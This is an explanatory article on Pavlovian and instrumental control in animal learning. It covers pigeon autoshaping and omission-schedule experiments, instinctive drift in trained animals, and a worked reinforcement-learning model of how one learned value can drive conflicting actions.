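# Pavlovian and instrumental control: how one learned value can drive conflicting actions

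## What are Pavlovian and instrumental control, and what do they share?

Pavlovian and instrumental control are two ways in which learning about reward and punishment shapes what an animal does. Under Pavlovian control, predicting a reward or punishment triggers a fixed response, such as approaching a sign of food or freezing at a sign of danger. Under instrumental control, the animal selects an action based on the results that action has produced or is likely to produce. The two usually favour the same behaviour, but when they conflict, an animal can lose food by making the response that expecting food triggers.

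In 1968, Brown and Jenkins placed hungry pigeons in a small chamber with a feeder and, above it, a disc called a key that could light up. Every so often the key lit for some seconds and then grain arrived, whatever the bird had done in the meantime. Brown and Jenkins wanted to know whether this procedure could replace the usual hand-training, in which an experimenter rewards a bird for each step closer to pecking the key. They found that it could. Of their 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the lit key at some point in 160 trials, and most first pecked between trials 20 and 40, according to Lewon and Domjan (2026) in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. Birds in control groups, for which the light did not come before the grain, did not reliably peck. Psychologists call this effect autoshaping, in which an animal comes to peck or touch a cue merely because the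 cue precedes food. The lit key has become a reward cue, a stimulus that predicts reward.

### Procedures and kinds of control

A procedure is what the experimenter arranges. In a Pavlovian procedure, food follows the cue regardless of what the animal does. In an instrumental procedure, food depends on an action, such as pressing a lever. Control refers to what produces the behaviour, which can't be determined from the procedure alone. B. F. Skinner and the researchers who followed him treated the pigeon's peck as a model instrumental action, but Brown and Jenkins produced it with a Pavlovian procedure. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) point out in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that pigeons start pecking reliably sooner under a Pavlovian procedure than when food comes only after a peck.

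Pavlovian and instrumental control differ in whether the behaviour depends on its consequences. A Pavlovian response follows automatically from a prediction, "irrespective of the benefit of that action" (*Goals and Habits in the Brain*). The repertoire is small. In *Reframing dopamine*, Lloyd and Dayan (2023) list approach and engagement for cues that predict reward, and withdrawal and inhibition for cues that predict punishment. *Safety out of control* describes these as generic preparations, which a cue can trigger alongside responses aimed at the particular outcome. Rats showed both kinds of response in an experiment that Lewon and Domjan recount, in which a lit lever slid into the chamber shortly before a reward. Although responding to the lever earned them nothing, the rats always approached it. They licked and gnawed a lever that preceded food, but mostly sniffed and pawed one that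 preceded rewarding brain stimulation.

*Pavlovian impatience* gives the example of someone who has learned to decline a drink so as to be rested tomorrow, but may still take a sip when the glass is in view. Pavlovian responses can also help when the correct action is to approach, because they make the animal approach faster. Trainers use this to get an animal to engage with a lever or key.

### Why nearly every situation contains both

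When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the learning is instrumental, but the task also creates the conditions for Pavlovian learning. The rat sees and touches the lever as it presses, so food follows those sights and sensations as well as the press. Lewon and Domjan argue that every instrumental procedure has a situation, a response and an outcome, so it always pairs the situation with the outcome, which is all that Pavlovian learning needs.

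A Pavlovian procedure can also produce instrumental learning by accident. A pigeon in Brown and Jenkins's chamber may happen to peck just before the grain arrives, and the grain may then reward the peck. Brown and Jenkins therefore concentrated on each bird's first peck, which no earlier reward for pecking could explain. Their argument holds for the first peck but leaves open what sustains later pecking.

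An omission schedule deals with that problem by cancelling the food on any trial in which the animal makes the response. Sheffield devised it to test whether accidental reward explained the salivation of Pavlovian-trained dogs, and other researchers later used it with pigeons pecking keys. Food never follows the response, so it cannot have rewarded it. But food still follows the cue whenever the animal refrains. As long as the animal sometimes does so, instrumental learning favours holding back while the cue's prediction of food favours responding, so any responding that persists counts as evidence of Pavlovian control. Pigeons do keep pecking under such a schedule, even though they lose grain by doing so.

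Experiments can isolate Pavlovian control, but no equivalent test exists for instrumental control, so it is much harder to show that a behaviour is purely instrumental. Lewon and Domjan argue that ruling out Pavlovian learning would require breaking the link between situation and outcome, which cannot be done without dismantling the instrumental procedure itself.

Threats can create a similar conflict. A rat may have to press a lever within ten seconds of a tone to avoid a shock, while the tone promotes freezing because it predicts the shock. Clean omission schedules are harder to design with threats because animals respond to a threat in several ways, so the experimenter has no single reflex to penalise. Dayan and colleagues mention withdrawal, freezing and, in extreme cases, attack.

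### The quantities an animal has to learn

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning from reward, makes these ideas precise. Its basic quantity is the learned value, v, which is the reward an animal expects in a situation, whatever action it takes.

v = E[r | situation]

Here r is the reward and E is the expected, or long-run average, amount. "Whatever action" means that v averages over the actions the agent might take. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, defines the value of a situation as the total future reward an agent expects if it keeps choosing as it does now, with an optional discount on later rewards. If the agent changes its behaviour, v changes too. For a pigeon that gets grain or no grain at the end of each trial, v is the average amount of grain per lit key.

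Learning runs on the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted:

prediction error = r − v

After each trial the animal moves its estimate some fraction of the way towards what happened. The fraction, η, is the learning rate:

v(t+1) = v(t) + η(r − v(t))

Suppose η is 0.2, a portion of grain counts as 1, and the pigeon starts with no expectation.

| Trial | v before | Reward | Prediction error | v after |
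|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.488 |

The steps shrink as the grain becomes less surprising, and v approaches 1. If the feeder failed on the fourth trial, the error would be −0.488 and v would drop to about 0.39. These updates make v a weighted average of past rewards, with more weight on recent ones, as the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives. The value 0.488 is the sum of 0.2 from the latest portion of grain, 0.16 from the one before and 0.128 from the first.

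Animals seem to learn from prediction errors, not from pairings alone. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter adds a light to it, the animal learns little about the light, even after many pairings with food. The rule gives this result because the tone already brings the prediction to 1 and the food is worth 1, so no error remains. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain plausibly carry this error signal. They fire more at an unexpected reward, shift their response to the cue once the cue predicts the reward, and fall below their resting rate when a predicted reward doesn't come. When experimenters artificially stimulate these neurons during the tone-and-light experiment, animals do learn about the light. This is good evidence that prediction error drives learning, though Jensen notes that other findings have challenged the simple equation of dopamine with reward prediction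 error, and that some theorists now extend it to quantities such as salience and movement.

For choosing between actions, v is too coarse. The animal needs an action value, q, for each thing it could do:

q(a) = E[r | situation, action a]

It can learn q by the same rule, but it updates q only for the action just taken. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the animal expects on average.

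advantage(a) = q(a) − v

A rule must then turn these scores into behaviour. A common one is softmax choice, which makes higher-scoring actions more probable without making them certain:

p(a) = exp(µ·q(a)) / Σ exp(µ·q(b))

The sum runs over all actions b, and µ sets how strongly the animal favours the better one. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the animal chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time when µ is 1 and about 95 per cent when µ is 3. Replacing action values with advantages subtracts the same v from every score, which leaves these probabilities unchanged. As Dayan and colleagues observe, the value of the situation therefore has no effect on purely instrumental choice.

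The action values don't explain why 68 of 70 pigeons took to pecking the key in autoshaping. Grain arrives whether or not the pigeon pecks, so with enough experience q for pecking and q for holding back both settle at 1. Both advantages are then zero, and softmax choice makes the two actions equally likely. Early in training, q would be higher for holding back, because an untrained bird seldom pecks the key. The value of the situation, however, rises with each portion of grain.

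### Three readings of "one value"

Dayan and colleagues argue that one value, learned from one reward signal, drives both the choice of actions that earn reward and a fixed set of approach and withdrawal responses. In their model, this value, v, makes an animal more likely to take whichever action is its built-in response to predicted reward, even when that action makes it lose the food.

If the thesis is right, a conflict of this kind does not require a second goal. Dayan and colleagues attribute it to the different actions that Pavlovian and instrumental control produce, whereas explanations of human self-control often assume competing goals. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, for instance, set a deliberative system with long-term aims against an affective system with only short-term ones, and on their account the dieter who eats the cream bun has let the affective system win. Pavlovian and instrumental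 control can instead attach value to the same thing and still prompt different actions. Animals will learn to press a lever just to switch on a light that used to precede food, so the light has value for instrumental control. It also has value for Pavlovian control, which makes the animal approach the light once it is on.

"One value" can mean several things, however, and the evidence for one meaning may leave another untouched.

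The most modest claim is that both controllers learn from the same reward signal. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) models human choice this way. The model's Pavlovian part learns how much reward follows each stimulus, and its instrumental part learns how much follows each combination of stimulus and action. Both parts use the same learning rule, but they store separate values, which can differ widely. For example, if a pigeon on an omission schedule pecks on half the trials, the lit key is worth 0.5, pecking is worth 0 and not pecking is worth 1, all learned from the same grain.

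A stronger claim is that a single stored number drives both reflexes and choices, so anything that changed it would alter both. The 2006 model only partly fits this claim. Its v drives the Pavlovian push, but v cancels out of the comparison between actions, which depends on the separately stored q values. In other designs, the two kinds of control share more. Jensen describes an agent that looks one step ahead and picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and value of the next situation. This agent uses the stored values of situations to select actions, and the same values could also trigger approach.

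A further claim is that the two controllers have the same goals, meaning that they value the same outcomes. "No second goal" depends on this claim, and a shared reward signal does not guarantee it. Suppose a pigeon learns about the lit key while hungry and then eats its fill. If its action values adjust but the value of the key stays where hunger left it, the bird may approach a cue for food it no longer needs. Dayan and colleagues give both controllers the same goals in their model, but they also describe Pavlovian approach based on values that don't match the animal's present needs. Conversely, two controllers with entirely separate stores could still value the same outcomes.

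Any such comparison also has to specify whether the instrumental control is habitual or goal-directed. Cohen, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual example of a rat pressing a lever. Under habitual control, the rat presses even when it is not hungry. Under goal-directed control, it uses an internal model of what pressing will bring, and presses only when hungry. For simplicity, the 2006 model includes only a habitual instrumental controller.

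## Do animals keep responding when the response cancels their food?

Many animals keep responding, some for hundreds of trials, but the amount of responding varies so much between experiments that researchers still disagree about how strong the effect is. The question grew out of work on autoshaping, in which Brown and Jenkins had shown that a light must signal grain to produce a pigeon's first peck but could not tell whether the grain rewarded later pecks.

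Sheffield's omission schedule could settle this, and it had already given a clear answer for salivation. Lewon and Domjan recount that Sheffield's dogs learned to salivate to a signal for food even though salivating cancelled the food, and one dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials. That result did not challenge most accounts of voluntary action, because Skinner had already assigned glandular responses to Pavlovian learning. Pecking was a harder case for those accounts because it uses the skeletal muscles.

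### Williams and Williams's pigeons

In 1969, Williams and Williams applied the omission schedule to pecking. They lit a key for six seconds, then gave the pigeon grain if it had not pecked the key. A peck turned the light off at once and cancelled the grain for that trial. For 10 of the 13 birds, this rule held from the first trial, so grain never followed a peck. All ten began to peck anyway, and nine kept pecking. The other three had first learned to peck when pecking still produced grain. When Williams and Williams moved birds with this history to the omission schedule, their pecking fell slightly but continued for more than 1,000 trials. Psychologists call this continued pecking negative automaintenance.

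The pigeons lost food by pecking. Only one, P19, collected more than 90 per cent of the grain on offer, according to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014). *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (Schwartz, 1972) reports that 10 of the 13 birds pecked on fewer than 47 per cent of trials. Most of the pigeons therefore lost roughly between a tenth and a half of their grain, which is a lot for a hungry bird, though the typical bird held back more often than it pecked.

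Pecking rose and fell in waves, as one would expect if the light's prediction of grain drives it. That prediction strengthens when the bird doesn't peck and grain follows the light, and weakens when the bird pecks and no grain comes. Holding back for a while therefore rebuilds the prediction that makes the bird peck.

Williams and Williams ran three further experiments. One confirmed that birds peck the key only if some grain follows its light. In another, a second key lit up and went dark together with the first, but pecks at it had no effect. The pigeons still pecked, but mostly at the second key, so they kept more of their grain. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two keys without warning, the birds soon switched keys.

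The experiment suggests that the pigeons could not stop pecking but could choose where to peck. Both keys lit up together before grain, so the timing of the lights alone gave a bird little reason to prefer one. Instrumental learning could explain the preference, because grain followed pecks at the harmless key but never followed pecks at the key that cancelled it. This also limits what the experiment can show about Pavlovian control, since grain could have rewarded pecking at the harmless key.

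The last experiment added a key that stayed lit and changed position after each trial. Pecks at this key were also harmless, and pigeons pecked it when it was the only key available. But they rarely pecked it when there was also a key that lit up just before the grain came, even if pecking that other key cancelled the food. The birds went for lights whose onset signalled that grain was close, rather than for any key that was safe to peck.

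### Do the birds notice what pecking costs?

A pigeon might keep pecking because it has never learned that pecking cancels the grain. The pecking would then reflect a failure of instrumental learning rather than a conflict between two kinds of control. Counting pecks under an omission schedule can't rule this out, and comparing the count with that under ordinary autoshaping doesn't help much. Birds on the omission schedule get less grain, so the light predicts food less reliably, and they might peck less for that reason alone.

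Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* (1972), removed this difference by giving each of eight pigeons two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the grain. When it was white, pecking had no effect on the grain, and the experimenters matched the frequency of grain to what the bird had obtained on red trials, a method called yoking. A pigeon that pecked on half of the red trials, and so got grain on the other half, would also get grain on half of the white trials.

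Yoking gives both colours the same learned value, v, but leaves the action values different. For the pigeon that pecks half the time, v is 0.5 for both colours. On red, as on any omission schedule, holding back is worth more than pecking, but on white the two are worth the same. Any difference in pecking between the colours must therefore come from the effect of pecking on food.

All eight birds pecked substantially more on white. They also preferred white on occasional trials when both colours appeared side by side, and their behaviour shifted when the experimenters reversed the meaning of the colours. Pigeons evidently learn that pecking cancels their grain. This learning reduces the pecking but doesn't eliminate it, which is the pattern a conflict would produce.

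In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), the same two researchers, Schwartz and Williams, timed how long the beak stayed in contact with the key. Almost all pecks under an omission schedule lasted less than 20 milliseconds. When pigeons got grain for a set number of pecks or for the first peck after a set time, their pecks generally lasted two to five times as long. A pigeon's earliest pecks were short under every procedure. When the experimenters rewarded pecks selectively by length, the reward affected the rate of long pecks but not the rate of short ones.

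Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding behavior and that food increases them directly, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. If so, an ordinary counter combines two kinds of peck, one under Pavlovian control and the other under instrumental control. This would explain why pigeons still make some pecks on an omission schedule.

This explanation fits the results with the red and white keys less well. If nearly all pecks under omission are short, and reward does not affect short pecks, the eight pigeons should have had trouble pecking less on red. The extra pecks on white may have been long ones, which grain sometimes followed by chance. Or the birds may have learned to stay away from the red key and so had fewer opportunities to peck it. Either would let consequences reduce the total number of pecks without affecting the short peck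 itself, but neither follows from the measurements of peck length alone.

### Does the light going off reward the peck?

In Williams and Williams's procedure, a peck turned the light off immediately. On trials without a peck, the light went off just as the grain arrived, so a pigeon could come to value the light going off, much as animals come to value other signals that accompany food. Hursh, Navarick and Fantino (1974) held that switching off the light therefore rewards the peck. If they are right, pecking under omission is instrumental behaviour after all, maintained by a small immediate reward even though pecking cancels the larger reward of grain.

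The waves in the birds' pecking can't be used to choose between the explanations because, as Schwartz worked out, this one predicts them too. Trials without a peck would raise the value of darkness and trials with a peck would lower it, so pecking would rise and fall accordingly.

Schwartz had tested the idea two years before Hursh and colleagues published, using four pigeons with no previous training. The key lit for six seconds and then stayed lit through four seconds of access to grain. Because the light now went off when the meal ended, darkness should have become unpleasant, if it acquired any value at all. For two of the birds, a peck still turned off the light and ended the trial. For the other two, a peck cancelled the grain but left the light on for its full six seconds, so pecking gained them nothing.

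The two birds that could still turn off the light pecked on 50 and 47 per cent of trials, and the two that could not pecked on 66 and 65 per cent. With only two birds in each group, the difference means little, and Schwartz attributed it to the usual variation between pigeons. But all four pecked more than most of Williams and Williams's birds had, although the explanation based on darkness predicted that they would peck much less.

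Four pigeons are enough to show that pecking can persist without being rewarded by the light going off, but that reward may still have contributed to the pecking in the original experiment. Schwartz also seems to have strengthened the link between light and grain by keeping the key lit while the bird ate. This may have made the key unusually attractive and pecking it harder to resist.

### Pigeons that nearly stopped

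Other laboratories found much less pecking. Powell and Kelly (1976) compared pigeons with crows, and six of their eight pigeons nearly stopped pecking under an omission schedule. The most direct challenge was Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen's *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), in which 12 pigeons spent 17 to 27 sessions on an omission schedule. Some of the birds had first had 14 to 16 sessions of autoshaping, some had had 168 to 237, and some had had 4 to 10 sessions in which pecking earned grain. Pecking almost disappeared regardless of this history, falling to an average of 1.3 responses a minute. Sanabria and colleagues also fitted a curve to each bird's decline, and the curves levelled off near the rate at which untrained pigeons peck a key.

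Most of the older reports count trials with at least one peck, while Sanabria and colleagues count pecks per minute, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If their rate of 1.3 responses a minute refers to time with the key lit, it comes to about one peck for every eight lights of six seconds each. That would put their average bird close to P19, the exception among Williams and Williams's birds.

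| Experiment | Pigeons | Earlier training with the key | What a peck did to the light | Pecking under omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Williams | 13 | None for 10 birds; pecking paid for 3 | Turned it off | Below 47% of trials for 10 of 13 |
| Schwartz, first pair | 2 | None | Turned it off | 50% and 47% of trials |
| Schwartz, second pair | 2 | None | Nothing | 66% and 65% of trials |
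| Sanabria and colleagues | 12 | Autoshaping, or pecking paid | Nothing | About 1.3 pecks a minute |

No single difference in procedure explains the results. In Sanabria and colleagues' experiment, as Lesaint and colleagues describe it, the key stayed lit for a fixed time whatever the bird did. Pecking collapsed once it could no longer produce darkness, which on its own supports Hursh and colleagues. But Schwartz's second pair pecked on two-thirds of trials under the same rule. Earlier training doesn't fully explain the difference either. All of Sanabria and colleagues' birds had encountered the key before omission began, and most of the persistent peckers had not, but the three experienced birds in the 1969 experiment also kept pecking. The overlap of light and grain in Schwartz's procedure could have made a difference, but Williams and Williams got sustained pecking without it. Lesaint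 and colleagues suspect that the pigeons themselves differed.

The near-disappearance of pecking is hard to reconcile with a strong Pavlovian account. A pigeon that rarely pecks gets grain after almost every light, so the key predicts food very well and the tendency to approach it should be close to its maximum. Yet Sanabria and colleagues likened the remaining pecking to what is left after extinction, a procedure in which the light stops predicting food. In their birds, knowledge of the consequences almost completely overrode the tendency to peck, which contradicts the claim that pigeons in general cannot help pecking a key that predicts grain.

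The evidence that birds start pecking is stronger than the evidence that they continue. All ten of Williams and Williams's untrained birds started to peck although no peck had ever been followed by grain, and neither accidental reward nor an old habit can explain that. The later experiments cast doubt on how long such pecking lasts and how much of it remains.

Birds that stop pecking also still approach the key. A standard omission schedule doesn't discourage this, because the apparatus registers only contact with the key, so a bird that walks over, stretches out its neck and stops short still gets its grain. Counting pecks therefore underestimates how much the light still attracts the bird. Counting lever presses in rats has the same problem, so *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation* separately scored how often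 rats bit, grabbed, touched, sniffed or turned towards a lever during omission training. However, continued approach is weaker evidence of Pavlovian control than continued pecking, because approaching doesn't cancel the food, and the food may even reward it.

### Newly hatched chicks and other animals

Adult pigeons might peck the lit key out of habit, after a lifetime of pecking at grain and eating it. If so, an omission schedule couldn't undo the habit, because the rewards that built it came before the experiment. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested this explanation with chicks that had never fed themselves. They placed wet mash in the chicks' beaks by hand, in the dark, three times a day, and began training when the chicks were three or four days old.

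In each session a chick saw ten green and ten orange lights on two keys, and each light lasted six seconds. After one colour the experimenter lifted the chick out of the box and put a little food in its beak, while after the other the chick was handled the same way but got no food. Touching the key that predicted food cancelled the food, so these chicks were on an omission schedule from the start.

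All four chicks in the food group began to touch the key after 11 to 21 pairings of light and food. In the fifth and last session, they touched it on 20 to 90 per cent of the lights that predicted food. Four other chicks received food at times unrelated to the lights, and none of them touched a key. Another four received sand instead of food and also ignored the keys.

The form of the response depended on what the light predicted. Chicks awaiting food made quick pecks with an open beak, as chicks do at grain. Chicks awaiting water stretched out their necks slowly, kept the beak against the key and made scooping or nibbling movements, as chicks do at a drop of water. The food group made 137 pecks and 3 drinking movements at the key that predicted food, and the water group made 5 pecks and 142 drinking movements at the key that predicted water. The chicks had never used either sequence of movements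 to feed or drink. Food or water placed in the beak caused only swallowing and some restless movement, so their behavior at the key was not a copy of their reaction to the meal.

Woodruff and Starr concluded that chicks have the sequence from the start and that learning determines what triggers it. The observer who classified the movements also fed the chicks and so knew each chick's group. However, the two forms look very different, and a second observer who watched some sessions on a screen almost always agreed with the first. Five sessions are also too few to show whether the chicks would eventually have stopped.

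The same records show that the chicks kept approaching the key for longer than they kept touching it. Two of the four chicks in the food group approached the key on 23 of the 50 lights that predicted food but touched it on only 6. The other two touched it most of the times they approached.

Lesaint and colleagues cite omission experiments with rats and rabbits whose results resemble Williams and Williams's. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment in which Atnip slid an unlit lever into a rat's chamber before food and cancelled the food if the rat pressed the lever. The rats still came to press it. Lewon and Domjan also review an experiment by Cleland and Davey which shows that the response depends on the kind of cue. Rats approached a light that preceded food, but when a clicking sound preceded food, they went to the food cup and explored it, which put them in the right place to eat. A Pavlovian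 response is harmful only when the cue draws the animal into an action with bad consequences, whether an experimenter arranged them or they occur naturally.

### Coins the animals would not let go

Animal trainers had met the problem before anyone devised an omission schedule for pecking. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) reported failures from a business that had used food rewards, usually successfully, to train more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows, shop displays and television.

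One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin but was reluctant to let go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box and pulled it out again before releasing it. When the trainers asked for two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned it nothing, and the trainers gave up on the display.

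Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank and received food after four or five deposits. They worked fast at first. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. One eventually needed about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet and no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help and seemed to strengthen the behaviour.

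To get food, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide. About a fifth of them began dragging capsules back into the cage and hammering them on the floor, which forfeited the food, and some lost more than half of their capsules this way. They had performed well when the capsules lay still, and the dragging and hammering nearly always started after the capsules began rolling down the slide.

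Breland and Breland recognised each of these habits as part of how the species gets food in nature. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, pigs root, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects. They called the pattern instinctive drift: "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". Pavlovian learning fits the pattern well, though they did not use it as an explanation. A coin that regularly comes before food becomes a reward cue, and the animal starts to treat it like food. The cue gains strength with training, which would explain why pigs that had worked well for weeks got worse. The rolling capsules suggest that a cue also needs the right physical features to set off a particular feeding response.

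These cases are only suggestive evidence. Breland and Breland chose them more or less at random from their working experience, used no control groups and reported few counts. Of these animals, only the chickens with the capsules cancelled their reward outright. The raccoon and the pigs delayed their food, since a coin deposited late still produced it.

The pigs' behaviour may also be instrumental, but with a different reward from the one the trainer had in mind. Killeen (2014), in *Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, accepts that such misbehaviour should not occur if the response were aimed at the food, but adds that the experimenter may have misjudged the animal's goals. On Killeen's view, the acts that lead up to eating, such as chasing and handling prey, can be attractive in themselves, so a pig that roots a coin would be getting something it wants. Killeen's account also allows that hunger makes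 the whole sequence of food-getting acts more attractive. If so, a hungrier pig would root more, even though one might expect it to give up play for food. Breland and Breland's observations don't show which of the two explanations is correct.

### Chicks that had to walk away from food

A pigeon on the usual omission schedule loses no food by approaching. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built an alley in which approaching the food prevented a chick from eating. Forty chicks had learned to eat from a particular cup. For 20 of them, a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick stepped one centimetre towards the cup, the cup moved two centimetres away, widening the gap by one centimetre. To eat, the chick had to walk away and let the cup catch up, which narrowed the gap by one centimetre for every centimetre walked. For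 the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so ordinary approach still worked but took longer.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it. Chicks that could approach normally reached the food on 99 per cent of trials when the cup moved alone and on 94 per cent when the surroundings moved too. Chicks that had to walk away reached it on 35 and 22 per cent. They mostly chased the cup down the alley, and had not stopped doing so after a hundred trials. Hershberger then switched off the motor and put the same chicks in a normal alley, where they reached the cup on at least 97 per cent of trials, which showed that they were hungry enough and could walk well enough to get the food.

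Later writers have cited the experiment as a case of Pavlovian approach overriding instrumental learning. A visible cup of familiar food is a strong reward cue, the built-in response is to approach it, and the chicks kept doing so although it lost them the food. Hershberger instead proposed that a chick walks by continually reducing the distance it sees between itself and its goal. The apparatus reversed the effect of each correction, so every attempt to close the gap widened it. On this account the failure is one of steering, and would be expected whatever the chick was trying to reach. Hershberger changed how the cup moved but never its value to the chick, so the experiment can't show whether the expectation of food kept the chicks running after the cup.

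## How can one learned value push towards two opposite actions?

On an omission schedule, a key lights up and a pigeon gets grain only if it doesn't peck the key. Each portion of grain raises the value of holding back, but it also raises the value of the lit key, because the grain came after the light. In Dayan and colleagues' 2006 model, the second effect works against the first, so a bird that earns more grain also has a stronger tendency to peck.

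### From grain to action

The model gives the pigeon two actions. Withholding (N) always earns a reward of 1, and pecking (G, for "go") always earns 0. The learner keeps three numbers that start at zero: the learned value v of the lit key and the action values qN and qG. After every trial, prediction errors adjust v and the value of the action taken. With practice, qN rises to 1 and qG stays at 0. Because only withholding is rewarded, v approaches the share of trials on which the bird withholds.

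For a purely instrumental learner, v cancels out of softmax choice, which leaves

p(N) = σ(µ(qN − qG))

Here p(N) is the probability of holding back, µ is the sharpness of choice, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability and equals 1/2 at zero. When µ is 5, a fully trained bird of this kind holds back on 99.3 per cent of trials.

Dayan and colleagues then label pecking as the built-in response to predicted food and add a bonus of v to its score. The Pavlovian weight, ω, is the share of control that the built-in response receives, from 0 to 1. It multiplies the bonus, while 1 − ω multiplies the advantages:

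score(N) = (1 − ω)(qN − v)

score(G) = (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

Subtracting the second score from the first still removes the v inside the brackets, but the bonus stays:

p(N) = σ(µ[(1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv])

The difference between the action values pushes the bird towards holding back, while v pushes it towards pecking, even though the bird learned all of these values from the same grain.

The effect of ω appears within the first few trials. Two birds both have µ at 5 and a learning rate of 0.2, but ω is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Each starts with an even chance of pecking. If both hold back on the first trial and get grain, v and qN rise to 0.2. The first bird's probability of holding back again goes up to 0.65, but the second bird's drops to 0.35, so earning grain has made the second bird more likely to peck and lose the next grain. If it then pecks and gets nothing, v falls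 to 0.16 and its probability of holding back recovers slightly, to 0.39.

### Where the pecking settles

After long training, qN is 1, qG is 0 and v equals p(N). Putting these values into the formula gives an equation with one unknown:

v = σ(µ[(1 − ω) − ωv])

As v increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the equation has exactly one solution. With µ at 5, the bird ends up holding back on 95.5 per cent of trials when ω is 0.2, 69 per cent when ω is 0.5 and 38 per cent when ω is 0.8. In the last case v is 0.376, so the square bracket is 0.2 − 0.301, or −0.101, and multiplying by 5 and applying σ gives 0.376 again. The bird with ω at 0.8 earns less grain than an untrained one, which would hold back half the time by chance.

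The balance corrects itself because v falls after a run of pecks and rises after a run of successes, and the bonus rises and falls with it. Lesaint and colleagues describe the same feedback in their model of these experiments, where following one system's strategy strengthens the other system, so neither can dominate forever. Dayan and colleagues mention that such competition can make behaviour oscillate, as it did in Williams and Williams's pigeons, but they did not simulate the oscillations.

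More training would not help a bird at this balance point, because its action values are already correct. It pecks even though holding back has the higher value. As long as ω stays fixed, this conflict is a stable outcome of learning. The model explains it without assuming that pecking carries a hidden reward or that the bird has failed to learn that pecking loses it grain.

The model can produce both the persistent peckers and the birds that nearly stopped, if ω varies between birds. With µ at 5, a pigeon that pecks on 47 per cent of trials would have an ω of about 0.64, and one that pecks on two-thirds of trials, about 0.85. But a bird's pecking rate alone doesn't determine its ω, because the rate also depends on µ. A bird that pecks on a tenth of trials could have an ω of 0.3 and a µ of 5, or an ω of 0.47 and a µ of 20.

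### Why sharper choice can cost more grain

In this model, whether a bird that chooses more sharply makes fewer mistakes depends on ω, because µ multiplies the whole score, including the Pavlovian bonus. The table gives the long-run probability of holding back.

| ω | µ = 1 | µ = 5 | µ = 20 | µ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
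| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

When ω is 2/3, the action values contribute 1/3 in favour of holding back. The bonus contributes 2/3 of v, which is also 1/3 when v is 1/2. The two cancel, so µ multiplies zero and the result is σ(0) = 1/2, whatever the value of µ.

The last column follows from asking when the square bracket, (1 − ω) − ωv, can reach zero. If ω is below 1/2, the bracket stays positive even when v is at its maximum of 1, so a very sharp chooser always holds back. If ω is above 1/2, a bird that always held back would have a v of 1 and a negative bracket, and would start to peck. A bird that always pecked would have a v of 0 and a positive bracket, and would start to hold back. The only resting point is where the bracket is zero:

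v = (1 − ω)/ω

With ω at 0.8, this is 0.25. A bird that always takes the higher-scoring action holds back while v is below 0.25 and pecks while v is above it, so v stays close to 0.25. If each trial moves v only slightly, the bird collects about a quarter of the grain.

Sharper choice therefore increases the loss only when ω is above 2/3. When ω is between 1/2 and 2/3, it improves performance, but even perfectly sharp choice leaves some of the grain uncollected.

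### Assumptions and results

The modeller assumes the direction of the push. The learning rules don't make v favour pecking, and if the modeller labelled withholding as the built-in response, the same v would favour withholding. Dayan and colleagues note that the two actions are interchangeable for reinforcement learning and differ only because of the psychology of pigeons. The model therefore relies on experiments for the fact that birds peck when they expect food, and doesn't explain why they do. It works out how that tendency affects a learner that also knows which action is rewarded.

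The size of the push is also an assumption. Dayan and colleagues set the bonus equal to v for simplicity, and the exact thresholds depend on that choice. If the bonus were half of v, the bird would peck on half of the trials at an ω of 4/5 instead of 2/3. But whatever its exact size, a bonus that grows with success can still hold performance below the level the bird would reach by following its action values alone.

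Dayan and colleagues also expect the push to help when the built-in response is the rewarded one, and they use this to explain why autoshaping speeds up instrumental training. They did not simulate this case, and their formula doesn't produce the speed-up. If pecking earns grain and withholding earns nothing, the formula favours pecking over withholding by (1 − ω)qG + ωv. When both values start at zero, v can't exceed qG, because v is an average that includes the trials on which the bird withheld and got nothing. A larger ω therefore slows learning or has no effect. Producing the speed-up would require adding the bonus ωv without scaling down the advantages by 1 − ω.

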